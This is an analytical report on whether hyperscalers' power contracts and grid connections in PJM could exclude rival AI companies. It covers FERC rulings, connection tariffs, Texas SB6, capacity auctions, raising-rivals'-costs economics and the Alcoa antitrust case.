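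PJM's market monitor asked FERC to settle this in November 2025. The monitor argued that because PJM has a duty to provide reliable service to all its customers, it must be able to refuse large users it can't reliably serve. The monitor also wanted those users to wait in a queue until there were enough power plants and lines to serve them.

FERC denied the complaint on March 23, 2026. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) explains that the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any law or rule without the authority to reject large loads. Reliability standards require PJM to calculate how much capacity it needs and identify any shortage, but not to fix it. FERC added that the monitor had raised "very important issues," which it was considering in other cases.

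PJM therefore has no confirmed authority to refuse large data centers for lack of generation. The monitor lost because it did not meet its burden of proof, so FERC left open whether PJM could have that authority.

The parties disagreed about whether PJM should be able to refuse connections. Consumer advocates from four states and Delaware said that without that power, PJM's review of utilities' connection requests was little more than a formality. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania agreed that PJM lacked a way to manage growth, but he opposed "rationing" connections and wanted PJM to add power plants faster. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club thought the request was too vague and would interfere with the states' authority.

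The decision has mixed effects for a company worried about a dominant rival. PJM can't readily turn the company away on the grounds that its rival's data centers have used up the spare generation. But PJM can't readily turn the rival away either. The monitor's complaint was about reliability, so even if the monitor had won, PJM would not have gained a reason to limit how much one company may hold.

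### Why a connection is easier to hoard than energy

If Amazon doesn't use all the electricity it has contracted for, Talen can sell the rest to someone else. But a network customer's unused grid capacity isn't freed for others, because PJM and its utilities reserve enough capacity for the customer's full demand even if it draws power only occasionally.

Suppose a company gets 500 MW of network service but builds a data center that needs only 100 MW. The other 400 MW could amount to 3.5 million MWh a year that the company doesn't use. Its rivals can buy that electricity, but one next door may be unable to get it delivered because the planners are holding 400 MW of the local grid for the first company.

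Non-firm service could make this kind of hoarding less effective. A rival could use the idle 400 MW most of the time, and PJM would cut the rival's supply only when the grid was short. The new services are now for colocated data centers and other customers with their own generators, but FERC has asked PJM to consider similar services for other flexible users. If PJM adopts them, idle reservations will still keep rivals from getting firm service but will be less likely to keep them from getting any power.

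Most companies that ask for more than they need probably aren't trying to block anyone. A developer who doesn't know which utility can connect it first may apply to several and later drop all but one. The industry calls these speculative requests. Each utility may count the same project in its forecast, so the region appears to need more power plants and lines than it does.

Forecasts of demand from large users have been unstable, which makes it hard to plan the grid. FERC's June order cites a forecast in which Commonwealth Edison, the utility serving Chicago, expected 11 GW of extra demand from large users by 2040, 6 GW more than it had expected a year earlier. In the fall of 2026, utilities in PJM lowered their forecasts for large users, and the target for PJM's emergency purchase of capacity could fall from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop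 procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). The purchase is meant to cover the gap between supply and demand, so a modest change in the forecast can cause a much larger percentage change in the target.

### Deposits, milestones and minimum payments

Utilities and regulators can make it more expensive to hold an unused place in the connection queue. A deposit, especially a non-refundable one, discourages a developer from filing several requests for one data center. PJM's proposed fast track for power plants, as FERC described it in December 2025, would have required a large non-refundable study deposit and proof that the developer would control its site for three years. Similar conditions can apply to data centers.

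A construction milestone is a deadline for a step such as getting a building permit, starting work or drawing power. If the customer misses it, the utility can give some or all of the reserved capacity to someone else. This is the most direct remedy for hoarding because it frees the capacity, whereas a deposit only costs the holder money. But if the deadline is strict, an honest developer can lose capacity because its transformers arrive late.

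Milestones work only if someone checks whether projects meet them. In October 2026, the Department of Energy urged PJM to track whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department mainly wanted the right customers to pay for new generation, but the same information would show which connections were unused.

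The best-known example of a minimum payment comes from AEP Ohio, a utility whose territory includes many data centers around Columbus. Ohio's regulator approved the company's data center tariff in July 2025. New data centers larger than 25 MW must pay each month for at least 85% of the capacity they signed up for, even if they use less. The commitment lasts up to 12 years, including four years for demand to build up. Customers must also show that they can afford the commitment, and those that cancel must pay an exit fee.

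AEP Ohio said that requests from data centers then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. This suggests that many of the developers were not ready to commit, although some may have moved their projects to utilities with easier terms. The remaining 13 GW is still equal to 26 data centers of 500 MW each.

The tariff is less of an obstacle for a hyperscaler that wants to keep capacity away from others. At the $50,000 per megawatt used in the earlier example, holding 500 MW and using none of it would cost about $21 million a year, because the customer would pay for 425 MW. Over 12 years, that comes to $255 million, or less with a gradual start. AEP Ohio's actual charges are different, but even several times this amount would be small for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centers. A startup might not be able to afford it. Minimum payments are therefore effective at removing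 weak applicants, but they may leave more of the grid's capacity to the richest buyers.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas took a different approach with Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025. Most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority, so the state could make its own rules for both ordinary connections and colocation.

The law generally covers new users of 75 MW or more. An applicant has to pay at least $100,000 for the first study, show that it controls its site, and meet financial requirements set by the state's utility commission. It also has to disclose whether it has a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or withdraw this one. The minimum study fee would deter few serious developers, since it comes to $200 per megawatt for a 500 MW data center. The disclosure rule is more useful because it lets planners avoid counting the same project twice, though it doesn't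 cover requests in other states.

Senate Bill 6 is stricter about connecting a large new user directly to an existing power plant. The plant's owner has to notify ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, and ERCOT studies the effect on the system. The commission can then approve the arrangement, refuse it or attach conditions. For example, it can require the data center to reduce its demand at certain times, or the plant to make power available to the grid before an expected emergency. If the commission misses its deadline, the arrangement goes ahead.

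These rules apply to plants that were already operating as stand-alone generators in September 2025, with an exception for some plants and data centers under common ownership. New plants don't need this approval, which gives data center developers a reason to add supply instead of taking over a plant that other customers rely on. Texas can stop a company from diverting an existing plant's output through a direct connection, but this part of the law doesn't apply if the company buys the same output under a PPA and takes its power through the grid.

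## Counting how much supply one buyer holds and what that does to others

The rules on connections don't limit how much supply one company may hold across many plants. Whether its share is large depends heavily on the total it is measured against. Google's 3,590 MW from Constellation is about 2% of PJM's total supply, but the new capacity in that deal could be a third of what PJM adds over several years.

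### How to count

1. Choose the region. For a long-term contract in PJM, the whole of PJM is usually reasonable. For a grid connection, the region may be a single substation.
2. Choose the product: energy, capacity, carbon-free output or a long contract at a known price.
3. Choose the years, and count only contracts that deliver in those years.
4. List the buyer's contracts, including those of its subsidiaries and of developers that build for it.
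5. Separate new output from existing output, because new output adds to the total.
6. Separate grid-connected supply from colocated supply, which can reduce the capacity available to PJM.
7. Choose the total to divide by, and make sure it includes everything on the buyer's list.

A buyer's share of supply depends on the area over which it is counted. PJM's July 2026 capacity auction produced one price for the whole region, but only because a price cap applied. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) estimates that without the cap, capacity would have cost 40% more around Chicago than elsewhere. Transmission lines into that area limit how much outside capacity can serve it, so a buyer with a modest share of PJM's capacity could have a much larger share of what Chicago can use.

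### Where the data are

FERC requires most companies that sell electricity wholesale to file Electric Quarterly Reports, which are public. The reports list each contract's buyer, product and dates, and the quantities and prices of actual sales. They are the best place to start counting how much supply one buyer holds, but they leave out retail sales, so they would miss Amazon's purchases from Talen, its retail supplier. They also leave out purely financial contracts and most sales within Texas. A contract that starts in 2030 may not appear until much closer to that date.

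Company filings fill some of these gaps, though few give a price. Talen told investors how many megawatts Amazon would take and when, because the contract is a large part of Talen's business. It is a small part of Amazon's, so the seller's filings are usually more useful than the buyer's.

Auction results give reliable totals for each fuel and area but don't show who has contracted with which plant. A reactor with a 20-year contract can sell capacity in the auction just like one without. PJM may soon have a better list of these contracts. In June 2026 it began matching large users with suppliers of new capacity for contracts that often last ten years or more, according to PJM (2026). It also plans to subtract qualifying contracts from an emergency purchase of capacity, so it will need to see them.

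### Google's 3,590 MW against four totals

PJM measures both a plant's installed capacity, which is what it can produce, and its accredited capacity, which is lower because the plant might not be available when the grid is under most stress. PJM credits a reactor with roughly 95% of its installed capacity. Google's 3,590 MW is presumably installed capacity, so the totals should also be installed capacity.

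PJM had 202,288 MW of installed supply for the year starting in June 2028, including resources that can reduce demand. In PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), the accredited capacity PJM needs equals its forecast of peak demand multiplied by a reserve factor. For 2028/29, PJM needed 156,013 MW of accredited capacity and the factor was 0.9401, so the forecast peak was about 165,950 MW.

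Nuclear plants supplied 30,678 MW of accredited capacity, or about 32,300 MW installed. The total also has to include the 890 MW that Google's uprates will add.

The fourth total is the supply that a rival could still contract for and receive in the next few years. Nobody publishes it, but it can be estimated in at least two ways.

One way to estimate the supply left for other buyers is to count existing reactors. The utilities Dominion and AEP own roughly 5,800 MW of the nuclear fleet and use it for their own customers. Amazon has contracted for 1,920 MW at Susquehanna and Meta for about 2,600 MW from Vistra. That left about 22,000 MW available before Google signed. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because part of Meta's purchase is new output, or much lower, because owners may have sold output under contracts they haven't announced.

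The other is to count new supply. PJM's last two auctions brought in 774 MW and 525 MW of new, expanded or reactivated plants, an average of 650 MW a year. At that rate, PJM would add 2,600 MW of accredited capacity over the four years from 2029/30. All of Google's uprates should be running by the end of that period.

| Total | Size | Google's part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All installed supply in PJM | 202,288 MW | 3,590 MW | 1.8% |
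| Forecast peak demand | 165,950 MW | 3,590 MW | 2.2% |
| Nuclear fleet, with the uprates | 33,200 MW | 3,590 MW | 11% |
| Existing reactors open to a long contract | About 22,000 MW | 2,700 MW | 12% |
| New supply over four years at the recent rate | 2,600 MW accredited | 850 MW accredited | 33% |

The two nuclear rows are based on the assumption that all 2,700 MW of existing output comes from reactors. The last row is the least certain. PJM (2025) reported that developers had approval for more than 46,000 MW that they had not yet built. If they built all of it, Google's uprates would be about 2% of the new supply. But problems with permits, equipment and financing were delaying many of these projects, and developers often withdraw projects even after signing a connection agreement.

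The right total depends on the question. Installed supply is relevant to whether Google could control PJM's electricity in general, and its 1.8% share is clearly too small for that. For a company that wants to run on carbon-free power day and night, the relevant total is the nuclear fleet. For one that needs such a contract now to finance a data center, it is the capacity of the reactors still open to new contracts, and Google took about an eighth of that.

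Peak demand is the right total for measuring how much Google's data centers strain the grid, but a small percentage of it can still be a large part of a capacity shortage. If the data centers drew all 3,590 MW at the peak, PJM would need about 3,375 MW of accredited capacity for them. The uprates would cover about 850 MW of that. The remaining 2,525 MW or so is more than a third of the shortage PJM reported in July.

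The 33% probably reflects the least harm, though it looks the most alarming, because Google is helping to pay for that output and Constellation might not have added it without a buyer. A large share of existing output is more worrying than the same share of new output.

One buyer's share also leaves out what other large buyers hold. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have together announced contracts for about 9,100 MW of nuclear output in PJM, counting Crane and the planned expansions. That is a little over a quarter of the fleet's capacity once those projects are finished. The total combines different kinds of contracts, and the four companies compete with each other. But for a smaller AI company looking for a reactor, it matters little which of the four already has the output under contract.

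### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM's capacity auctions are an obvious place to look for evidence that large buyers are leaving too little for everyone else. The table shows the last five auctions, with the daily price per megawatt of accredited capacity. The fourth column gives the share of suppliers' revenue that PJM's market monitor attributes to data centers.

| Year from June | Price per MW-day | Suppliers' revenue | Part due to data centers | Reserve margin | Target margin |
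|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The reserve margin is the amount by which installed capacity exceeds the forecast peak. PJM sets its target so that it expects to run short on one day in ten years. The last two auctions were the first to fall short of the requirement across the whole region, by 6,516 MW and 6,831 MW. PJM points out that it will operate with thinner reserves and more risk, but that blackouts aren't certain.

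The higher capacity price is a minor expense for an AI company but a burden for some other customers. A 500 MW data center needs 470 MW of accredited capacity, which costs $56 million a year at $325 per megawatt-day. That is about $13 for each megawatt-hour, compared with about $1 at the 2024/25 price. Peter Cavan of the energy company Unison Energy, quoted in Utility Dive, estimates that a 10 MW industrial customer will pay about $70,000 a month for capacity in 2028, up from around $6,000 in 2024.

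The shortage of capacity may matter more than its price. PJM reran the July auction without the price cap, using the same offers. The price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago. Suppliers' revenue rose by $13.3 billion, but PJM got only 77 MW more. Suppliers might have offered more if they had expected a higher price, and PJM acknowledges that a cap can reduce investment. But the auction took place only 23 months before the capacity was due, instead of the usual three years or more, which left most developers too little time to build a plant in response. At least until 2028, then, paying more adds very little power and mostly affects who bears the cost.

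The capacity PJM has bought serves all its firm customers, including a rival data center that connects to the grid, so a rival isn't necessarily limited to 77 MW. When there isn't enough capacity, all firm customers share the risk.

### How much of the increase comes from data centers

The market monitor makes its estimate by removing existing and forecast data centers from the demand forecast, recalculating what the auction would have cost, and attributing the difference to data centers. For 2027/28, suppliers would have received $9.9 billion without data centers instead of $16.4 billion. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive that the difference over the last four auctions adds up to $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total.

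Once the price reaches the cap, extra demand creates a shortage instead of raising the price further. The fall in the yearly estimates from $9.3 billion to $6.3 billion therefore isn't evidence that data centers matter less.

The $29.4 billion is a rough estimate of how much data centers added to costs. The calculation removes all of them at once, so it doesn't show what any one company added. It also counts data centers that may never open. With less demand, some old plants might have closed, which would have pushed the price back up.

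PJM also introduced a stricter way of accrediting plants in 2025/26, when the price rose ninefold, and says this partly explains why suppliers have offered less capacity since. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, they estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They publish with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells access to the reconstructed model, so they have some interest in the finding.

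Their estimate and the monitor's can both be right. When supply is tight, removing either the data centers or the modeling errors might lower the price sharply, so the two amounts overlap and shouldn't be added or subtracted.

Capacity is also only part of the cost of electricity. It made up about 16% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, while energy made up 60%, according to Utility Dive. Total wholesale costs then rose another 46%, to $56.7 billion, in the part of 2026 that the monitor covered in August. Howland (2026) reports in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that data centers accounted for 9% of that total. That is much smaller than their 38% share in the latest capacity auction, and more relevant to a customer's whole bill.

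PJM may be unusual. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy's review, warns against blaming large users for every rate increase, since rates have risen a lot in some places where demand fell. It reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reached similar results except in PJM. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found that retail rates rose slightly, on average, in a set of US counties after their first data center arrived. That finding is weak evidence about northern Virginia, which has many data centers.

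### Modeling what happens by 2030

*Assessing Electricity Resource Adequacy in Pennsylvania and PJM* (2026), a study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, covers reliability instead of price. Synapse Energy Economics and two partners modeled which plants companies would build and close through 2040, then how often PJM would run short of power through 2030. PJM's standard is 0.1 days a year, or one day in ten years.

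| Scenario | Assumptions | Expected days with a shortage in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No new data centers | Growth in data centers stops | Below 0.1 |
| Reference | PJM's 2026 demand forecast and no new policies | 0.59 |
| High load and low supply | More data centers and fewer new plants | 13.2 |

The difference between the first two scenarios is good evidence that data centers are the main cause of the expected shortage. In the reference case, PJM would run short about once every 20 months.

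The third scenario is hard to believe. It has data centers in the PJM region adding more than 200 TWh of consumption between 2029 and 2030, while all US data centers together used 192 TWh in 2024, according to Smith and colleagues. The study presents it as a worst case, but it is probably better treated as a test of the model than as a basis for planning.

In both scenarios where PJM runs short, the cause is total demand outgrowing total supply. The results would be the same whether one company or a hundred owned the data centers. The study therefore supports a claim about data centers in general, not about a dominant buyer.

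### Higher prices and exclusion are different harms

Electricity prices and the supply left for others depend on how much power data centers consume, not on who has contracted for it. If Google contracted for 2,700 MW of existing output but never built the data centers, the plants would keep supplying the grid and the price increase wouldn't happen.

The contract gives Google an agreed price, while customers without such a contract are exposed to the auction price. It also prevents rivals from making the same deal with the same plants. This second effect is closer to exclusion, but a rival is excluded only if it can't get power on workable terms from anyone else.

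A plant owner also can't easily use a contract as a reason to hold capacity back, because most existing plants in PJM must offer their capacity in the auction. In July, sellers failed to offer 279 MW of required capacity, and PJM can refer such cases to FERC's investigators. PJM also tests whether a few sellers are so large that it can't meet its needs without them. The whole region failed that test in July, so PJM limited the prices existing plants could ask for. These protections are mostly against sellers. PJM's main rule about buyers covers those who try to push capacity prices down, while the concern here is that a buyer could push them up.

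PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortage to large users arriving faster than developers can get permits and build plants, which doesn't depend on who holds the contracts. Long-term contracts might even ease the shortage. *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, finds that investors are wary of building plants because nobody knows how many data centers will come or how PJM will change its rules. A 15- or 20-year contract for a new plant removes much of that doubt.

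If Google were excluding rivals, a rival would offer as much as Google pays, or more, and still find no seller able to deliver in time, while Google left some of its own power unused. Auction prices can't show whether this is happening. That would require records of refused offers and of how much electricity each buyer consumed.

### PJM's emergency purchase

PJM responded to the July shortage by proposing a one-time purchase of about 6,800 MW, with contracts of up to 15 years. It wanted to charge the cost to the large users causing the shortage and planned to take offers from September 30 to October 21. FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of concerns about how to divide the cost (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*), and PJM had to postpone the purchase.

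PJM (2026) filed an amended plan in late October. Under the plan, PJM would take offers during March 2027, set the final target on April 28 and publish the results on May 10. The target would reflect updated forecasts and any new supply that large users had already bought for themselves.

By then, utilities had lowered their forecasts. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that the target could be as little as 630 MW, Howland reports. PJM's reserve factor for 2028/29 gives the change in forecast demand that would account for this drop of 6,170 MW:

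6,170 MW ÷ 0.9401 = 6,560 MW less peak demand

6,560 MW ÷ 165,950 MW = 4%

A 4% cut in forecast peak demand would therefore remove nine-tenths of the shortage. Nobody can forecast demand two years ahead with an error much smaller than 4%, especially when developers ask several utilities to serve the same data center.

The mistake could have been expensive. PJM is willing to pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day. At that price, 6,800 MW would cost $1.4 billion a year, or about $21 billion over 15 years, while 630 MW would cost about $1.9 billion over the same period. If the purchase had gone ahead in the fall with the original target, customers might have been committed for 15 years to capacity they didn't need, or didn't need yet.

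The lower forecasts could also be wrong. PJM sets its reserve target on the assumption that it can't predict demand perfectly, and a company that cancels one data center may build another. But the accuracy of any estimate of a buyer's share of "scarce" supply depends on the forecast used, and an estimate made in July 2026 could have been badly out of date by November.

The same uncertainty affects the next regular auction, for 2029/30, which PJM scheduled for December 2026. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay the auction until it has removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. Bowring wants PJM to hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for data centers that can't bring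 their own power. This would protect households from paying for data centers that never open and make it easier to see how much each large buyer was asking for.

PJM buys capacity to meet a forecast, so a company can raise other customers' costs by requesting more connections than it will use, even if it has no contract with any power plant. Anyone watching for a chokepoint could miss this by counting only contracts.

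### Signs that a buyer holds more than it can use

A company that buys power to keep it from others should end up with more than it needs. A company whose data centers are behind schedule will also have a surplus, so the timing and pattern of the surplus are better evidence of motive than the surplus alone.

A simple test is to compare contracted output with the most the company's data centers could draw in the same region and year. The comparison should allow for refueling, since reactors typically produce about 92% of their maximum over a year, so 3,590 MW supplies an average of about 3,300 MW. It should also allow for growth in the company's demand over the length of the contract. Nobody outside Google can do this properly for PJM, because Google hasn't published the current and planned demand of each of its sites there.

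Several other signs are easier to observe, at least for a regulator:

- The buyer repeatedly pays for falling short of its minimum purchase. Talen's revenue from Amazon would include such payments, although its accounts might not list them separately.
- The buyer keeps a large grid connection but draws little from it for years after the building opens. The utility's meter records this.
- The buyer signs for more existing output while it is delaying or canceling data centers in the same region. The tracking of delayed, reduced and canceled projects that the Department of Energy has asked for would help here.
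- The buyer holds options for years in which it has no announced sites to supply.
- The buyer resells a lot of electricity. Wholesale resales should appear in the Electric Quarterly Reports.

The last sign can instead suggest that a buyer isn't withholding supply. A company that resells its surplus at the market price may have bought too much, but it isn't keeping the electricity from anyone. Nor is a buyer that pays for output it doesn't take, so an unused connection is a more serious sign than unused electricity.

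Four years is a reasonable time to wait before drawing conclusions about a buyer's unused capacity, since AEP Ohio gives new data centers that long to reach their full commitment. If a buyer still uses only half of its connection after that, has no construction under way, and refuses to release the rest to a rival that would pay for it, late transformer deliveries no longer convincingly explain the unused half.

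## Judging whether the contracts exclude rivals: economics and competition law

A company that pays for electricity or a grid connection it doesn't use loses money, so it would do this deliberately only if it gained more from its rivals' difficulties than it spent. Economists have worked out when that can happen. Courts use some of their reasoning, but a company can profit from excluding rivals and still pass the courts' tests.

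### How a company can profit from its rivals' higher costs

The best-known theory of exclusion is predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost until its rivals leave the market and then raises its price. This is risky because the company accepts certain losses for uncertain later profits. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, describe a strategy that can be profitable immediately. If a company makes production more expensive for its rivals, they sell less and it can charge more, even if none of them goes out of business.

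Their model has one large company and many small ones. The small companies produce until one more unit would cost them more than the market price, and the large company serves the remaining customers. When the small companies' costs rise, more customers are left for the large one. Raising those costs is profitable for the large company if the price it can charge for its usual output increases by more than its own average cost does.

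The model implies this formula for the price:

**Price rise = rivals' cost increase ÷ [1 + demand elasticity ÷ (rivals' market share × rivals' supply elasticity)]**

An elasticity is the percentage change in a quantity when the price changes by 1%. Suppose the rivals have half the market, the demand elasticity is 1 and the rivals' supply elasticity is 2. The market price then rises by half of any increase in the rivals' costs. If their costs rise by $20 a unit, the price rises by $10. The large company profits if raising their costs adds less than $10 to its own average cost.

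*Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) applies this idea to contracts between buyers and suppliers. It proposes that courts ask whether a contract unavoidably and significantly raises rivals' costs and, if so, whether this lets the company raise its own price. A contract that hurts a competitor but leaves customers with plenty of other sellers would pass this test.

They also explain why a large contract proves little by itself. When Google contracts for 2,700 MW of existing nuclear output, its rivals can no longer sign for that output, but Google no longer needs to buy the same 2,700 MW from someone else. Supply and demand in the rest of the market fall by the same amount, so the price need not change. A contract is more likely to raise rivals' costs if the buyer:

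- takes more than it uses, which removes more supply than demand;
- takes all the cheapest sources, leaving rivals with expensive ones;
- leaves so few uncommitted sellers that they can push up the price together;
- gets its suppliers to charge rivals more, or to refuse them.

The third possibility is relevant to nuclear power in PJM, because a handful of companies own most of the reactors.

Krattenmaker and Salop add that a buyer with a long-term contract may not have to pay the higher price it causes. A hyperscaler with a fixed-price PPA may simply have been planning ahead, but it has less reason than a newcomer to want cheap electricity for everyone.

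### When buying unneeded power pays

Buying power that a company doesn't need is profitable only under this condition:

**Extra profit from weakened rivals > cost of holding the power**

If a rival can get electricity elsewhere, its loss on each megawatt-hour is also limited to the difference between the market price and the cost of its next-best source.

Suppose the elasticities are the same as before, and a company runs 2,000 MW of servers all year, half of all the computing capacity in its market. It earns $1,000 for every megawatt-hour the servers use. It then buys another 500 MW of power that it doesn't need, at $75 per megawatt-hour, and keeps anyone else from using it. This costs $329 million a year, or $18.75 for each megawatt-hour of computing it sells. The purchase is profitable only if the price of computing rises by more than that.

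| | Rivals can buy other power for $95 | One rival can't get other power in time |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on rivals | Costs rise by $20 per MWh | 500 MW of servers stand idle |
| Rise in the price of computing | $10 per MWh | $62.50 per MWh |
| Company's extra revenue per year | $175 million | $1,095 million |
| Cost of the unneeded power | $329 million | $329 million |
| Result | Loses $153 million | Gains $766 million |

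The purchase fails in the first case, even on the generous assumption that buying 500 MW raises every rival's costs. In the second case, an eighth of the market's computing capacity is idle, and the price of computing rises by 6.25%. This is the 12.5% loss of capacity divided by 2, where 2 is the demand elasticity plus the product of the rivals' market share and their supply elasticity. The idle rival earns nothing from its servers, so it loses many times more than $20 per megawatt-hour.

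These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is realistic. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so making it somewhat more expensive does rivals little harm. Krattenmaker and Salop argue that, in general, raising the price of an input is unlikely to work as a strategy if the input is only a small fraction of rivals' costs. A long delay is far more harmful because the rival has already paid for chips, which age even while they sit unused.

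The result also depends on the company's market share, since it gains only on the computing it sells. With 5% of the market instead of half, it would gain about $76 million in the second case and lose money overall. It would break even at a share of about 20%. Its competitors would also get the higher price without paying for any of the unused power.

The example also assumes that the company can keep the electricity away from others. To do that under a contract like Amazon's with Talen, it would have to waste the electricity or persuade the plant's owner to generate less.

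A grid connection is much cheaper to hold, at about $21 million a year for an idle 500 MW connection with the minimum payment used earlier. If holding the connection kept the rival's servers off for the whole year, a company with as little as 1.5% of the computing market could profit. But this works only if the rival is already committed to that location, because a rival that is still choosing a site can go somewhere else.

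Outbidding other industries for electricity is not exclusion in this sense. Alcoa, the aluminum producer, warned in December 2025 that data centers will pay far more for power than smelters can afford, according to AlCircle's *Rising power costs put new smelters at risk, believes Alcoa*. This could make new smelters unviable, which is a real harm. But smelters don't sell computing, so their difficulties don't let a hyperscaler charge its customers more.

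### Contracts that deter a newcomer

Two other economic theories deal with contracts signed before a competitor arrives. In both, a seller locks in its customers, but similar reasoning applies to a buyer that locks in its suppliers.

Aghion and Bolton's *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987) studies a contract with an exit fee. In a version of their example with round numbers, a customer will pay up to $100 for a product that costs the existing seller $50 to make. A potential newcomer's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $100. Without a contract, the customer pays $50 if the newcomer's cost is below $50 and $100 otherwise, for an average of $75.

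The existing seller offers a price of $75 with a $50 exit fee. The customer has no reason to refuse, because its expected cost is the same as without the contract. But a newcomer now has to charge $25 or less to win the customer, so one with a cost of $40 stays out, even though it is the cheaper producer. The existing seller's average profit rises from $25 to about $31 at the newcomer's expense, partly because the seller collects the exit fee if the customer leaves.

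The equivalent in a PPA is the compensation a plant owner must pay if it sells the promised electricity to someone else. If the contract price is $75 per megawatt-hour and the compensation is $40, a rival has to offer $115. An AI company whose servers earn $1,000 per megawatt-hour could afford that, although a smelter probably couldn't. Compensation of this size therefore does little to stop one AI company from outbidding another. A clause that forbids the owner to divert the power at any price is a stronger barrier.

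*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) explains why many parties might accept exclusive contracts that leave them all worse off. Suppose ten plant owners have 200 MW each, and a new AI company needs 1,000 MW to be viable. If six owners promise to sell only to the established company, the newcomer can get at most 800 MW and gives up. Each owner would prefer to have two bidders, but an owner who expects the others to sign gains nothing by refusing, so it may accept a small payment to sign too.

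This is less likely to happen in PJM's nuclear market. The main owners are large companies with good lawyers, and any one of them produces enough power to make a newcomer viable. They also know that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are bidding against each other, and would want a lot of money to give up that competition. The theory is more worrying when the sellers are small owners of land, substations or gas plants who don't know what their neighbors have signed.

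### Alcoa and the power companies

The closest precedent involves aluminum, which, like computing, takes a lot of electricity to produce. In the late 1930s, making a pound of aluminum took about 10 kilowatt-hours, and water power was usually the cheapest source. Alcoa was the only US producer of new aluminum for decades. *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (Hand, 1945), the appeal opinion in the government's case against the company, describes contracts from 1895 onward under which Alcoa bought electricity. In at least three, the power company also promised not to supply anyone else for making aluminum.

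The government sued Alcoa in May 1912, and the company agreed to a court decree three weeks later. Hand's summary of that case could leave the impression that the decree struck down the promises about electricity. But the decree, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *U. S. v. Aluminum Company of America* (1912), doesn't mention a single power company. It cancels:

- parts of an agreement with a European producer that divided up the world's aluminum markets;
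- promises by two companies not to use bauxite, the ore of aluminum, to make the metal or to sell it for that purpose;
- a salt manufacturer's promise not to make aluminum;
- two businessmen's promise to stay out of the aluminum trade in most of the country for 20 years.

The decree also bans future deals that stop others from getting bauxite, alumina or aluminum. That list leaves out electricity.

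Alcoa had not told the government about several of the promises from power companies, and later said it had forgotten them. In the later case, *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1941), the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York (S.D.N.Y.) said that five contracts at Niagara Falls, dated 1895 to 1905, contained such promises. One expired in 1920, and the parties canceled the other four in 1921.

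The trial court considered the promises as evidence of Alcoa's intentions. It thought the company might have believed in good faith that they were legal, because the meaning of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, was still unclear when Alcoa made them. It also said it could not ban promises that had already ended. Neither court specifically ruled on whether the promises were lawful, so the case is a weaker precedent on electricity than it first appears.

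Krattenmaker and Salop tell a more dramatic version of the story, in which Alcoa paid utilities not to supply its competitors and bought no electricity from those utilities itself. They call this a "naked" exclusionary right. Their popular article *Exclusion and Antitrust* dates these deals to 1914, nine years after the last of the Niagara contracts. But Hand describes the promises as part of contracts under which Alcoa bought electricity. In a later case, Judge Miller also wrote that a series of five contracts required the Niagara Falls Power Company to supply Alcoa with power. Lopatka and Godek (1992) argue in *Another Look at ALCOA* that the theory of raising rivals' costs does not improve our understanding of the case.

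The distinction is still useful because a company may have many reasons to buy electricity, but the only benefit it gets from paying a supplier not to sell to others is its rivals' exclusion. Alcoa's contracts combined electricity purchases with such promises, and a PPA could too. None of the announced hyperscaler contracts described earlier is known to contain such a promise, but their full terms are mostly secret.

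### What the courts said about Alcoa's unused water power

The government also accused Alcoa of buying more water-power sites than it needed, in order to keep them from competitors. The trial court, the Southern District of New York, rejected the claim. At the end of 1937, Alcoa had about 306 MW of developed electric power in the United States, less than 3% of the country's hydroelectric capacity. Government statistics listed 1,883 undeveloped sites in 1935. The court also noted that German producers had overtaken Alcoa using only steam power, so a rival didn't need water power.

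The court added that a company may buy what it prudently expects to need. Good sites take years to plan and develop, so holding one unused for a while does not prove a bad motive. Hand took the same view of Alcoa's bauxite purchases, calling them innocent if they were for what Alcoa "honestly believed were its future needs". He thought the evidence on water power was just as weak. Alcoa had not fully used some of its sites, but its production had risen almost eightfold between 1912 and 1934.

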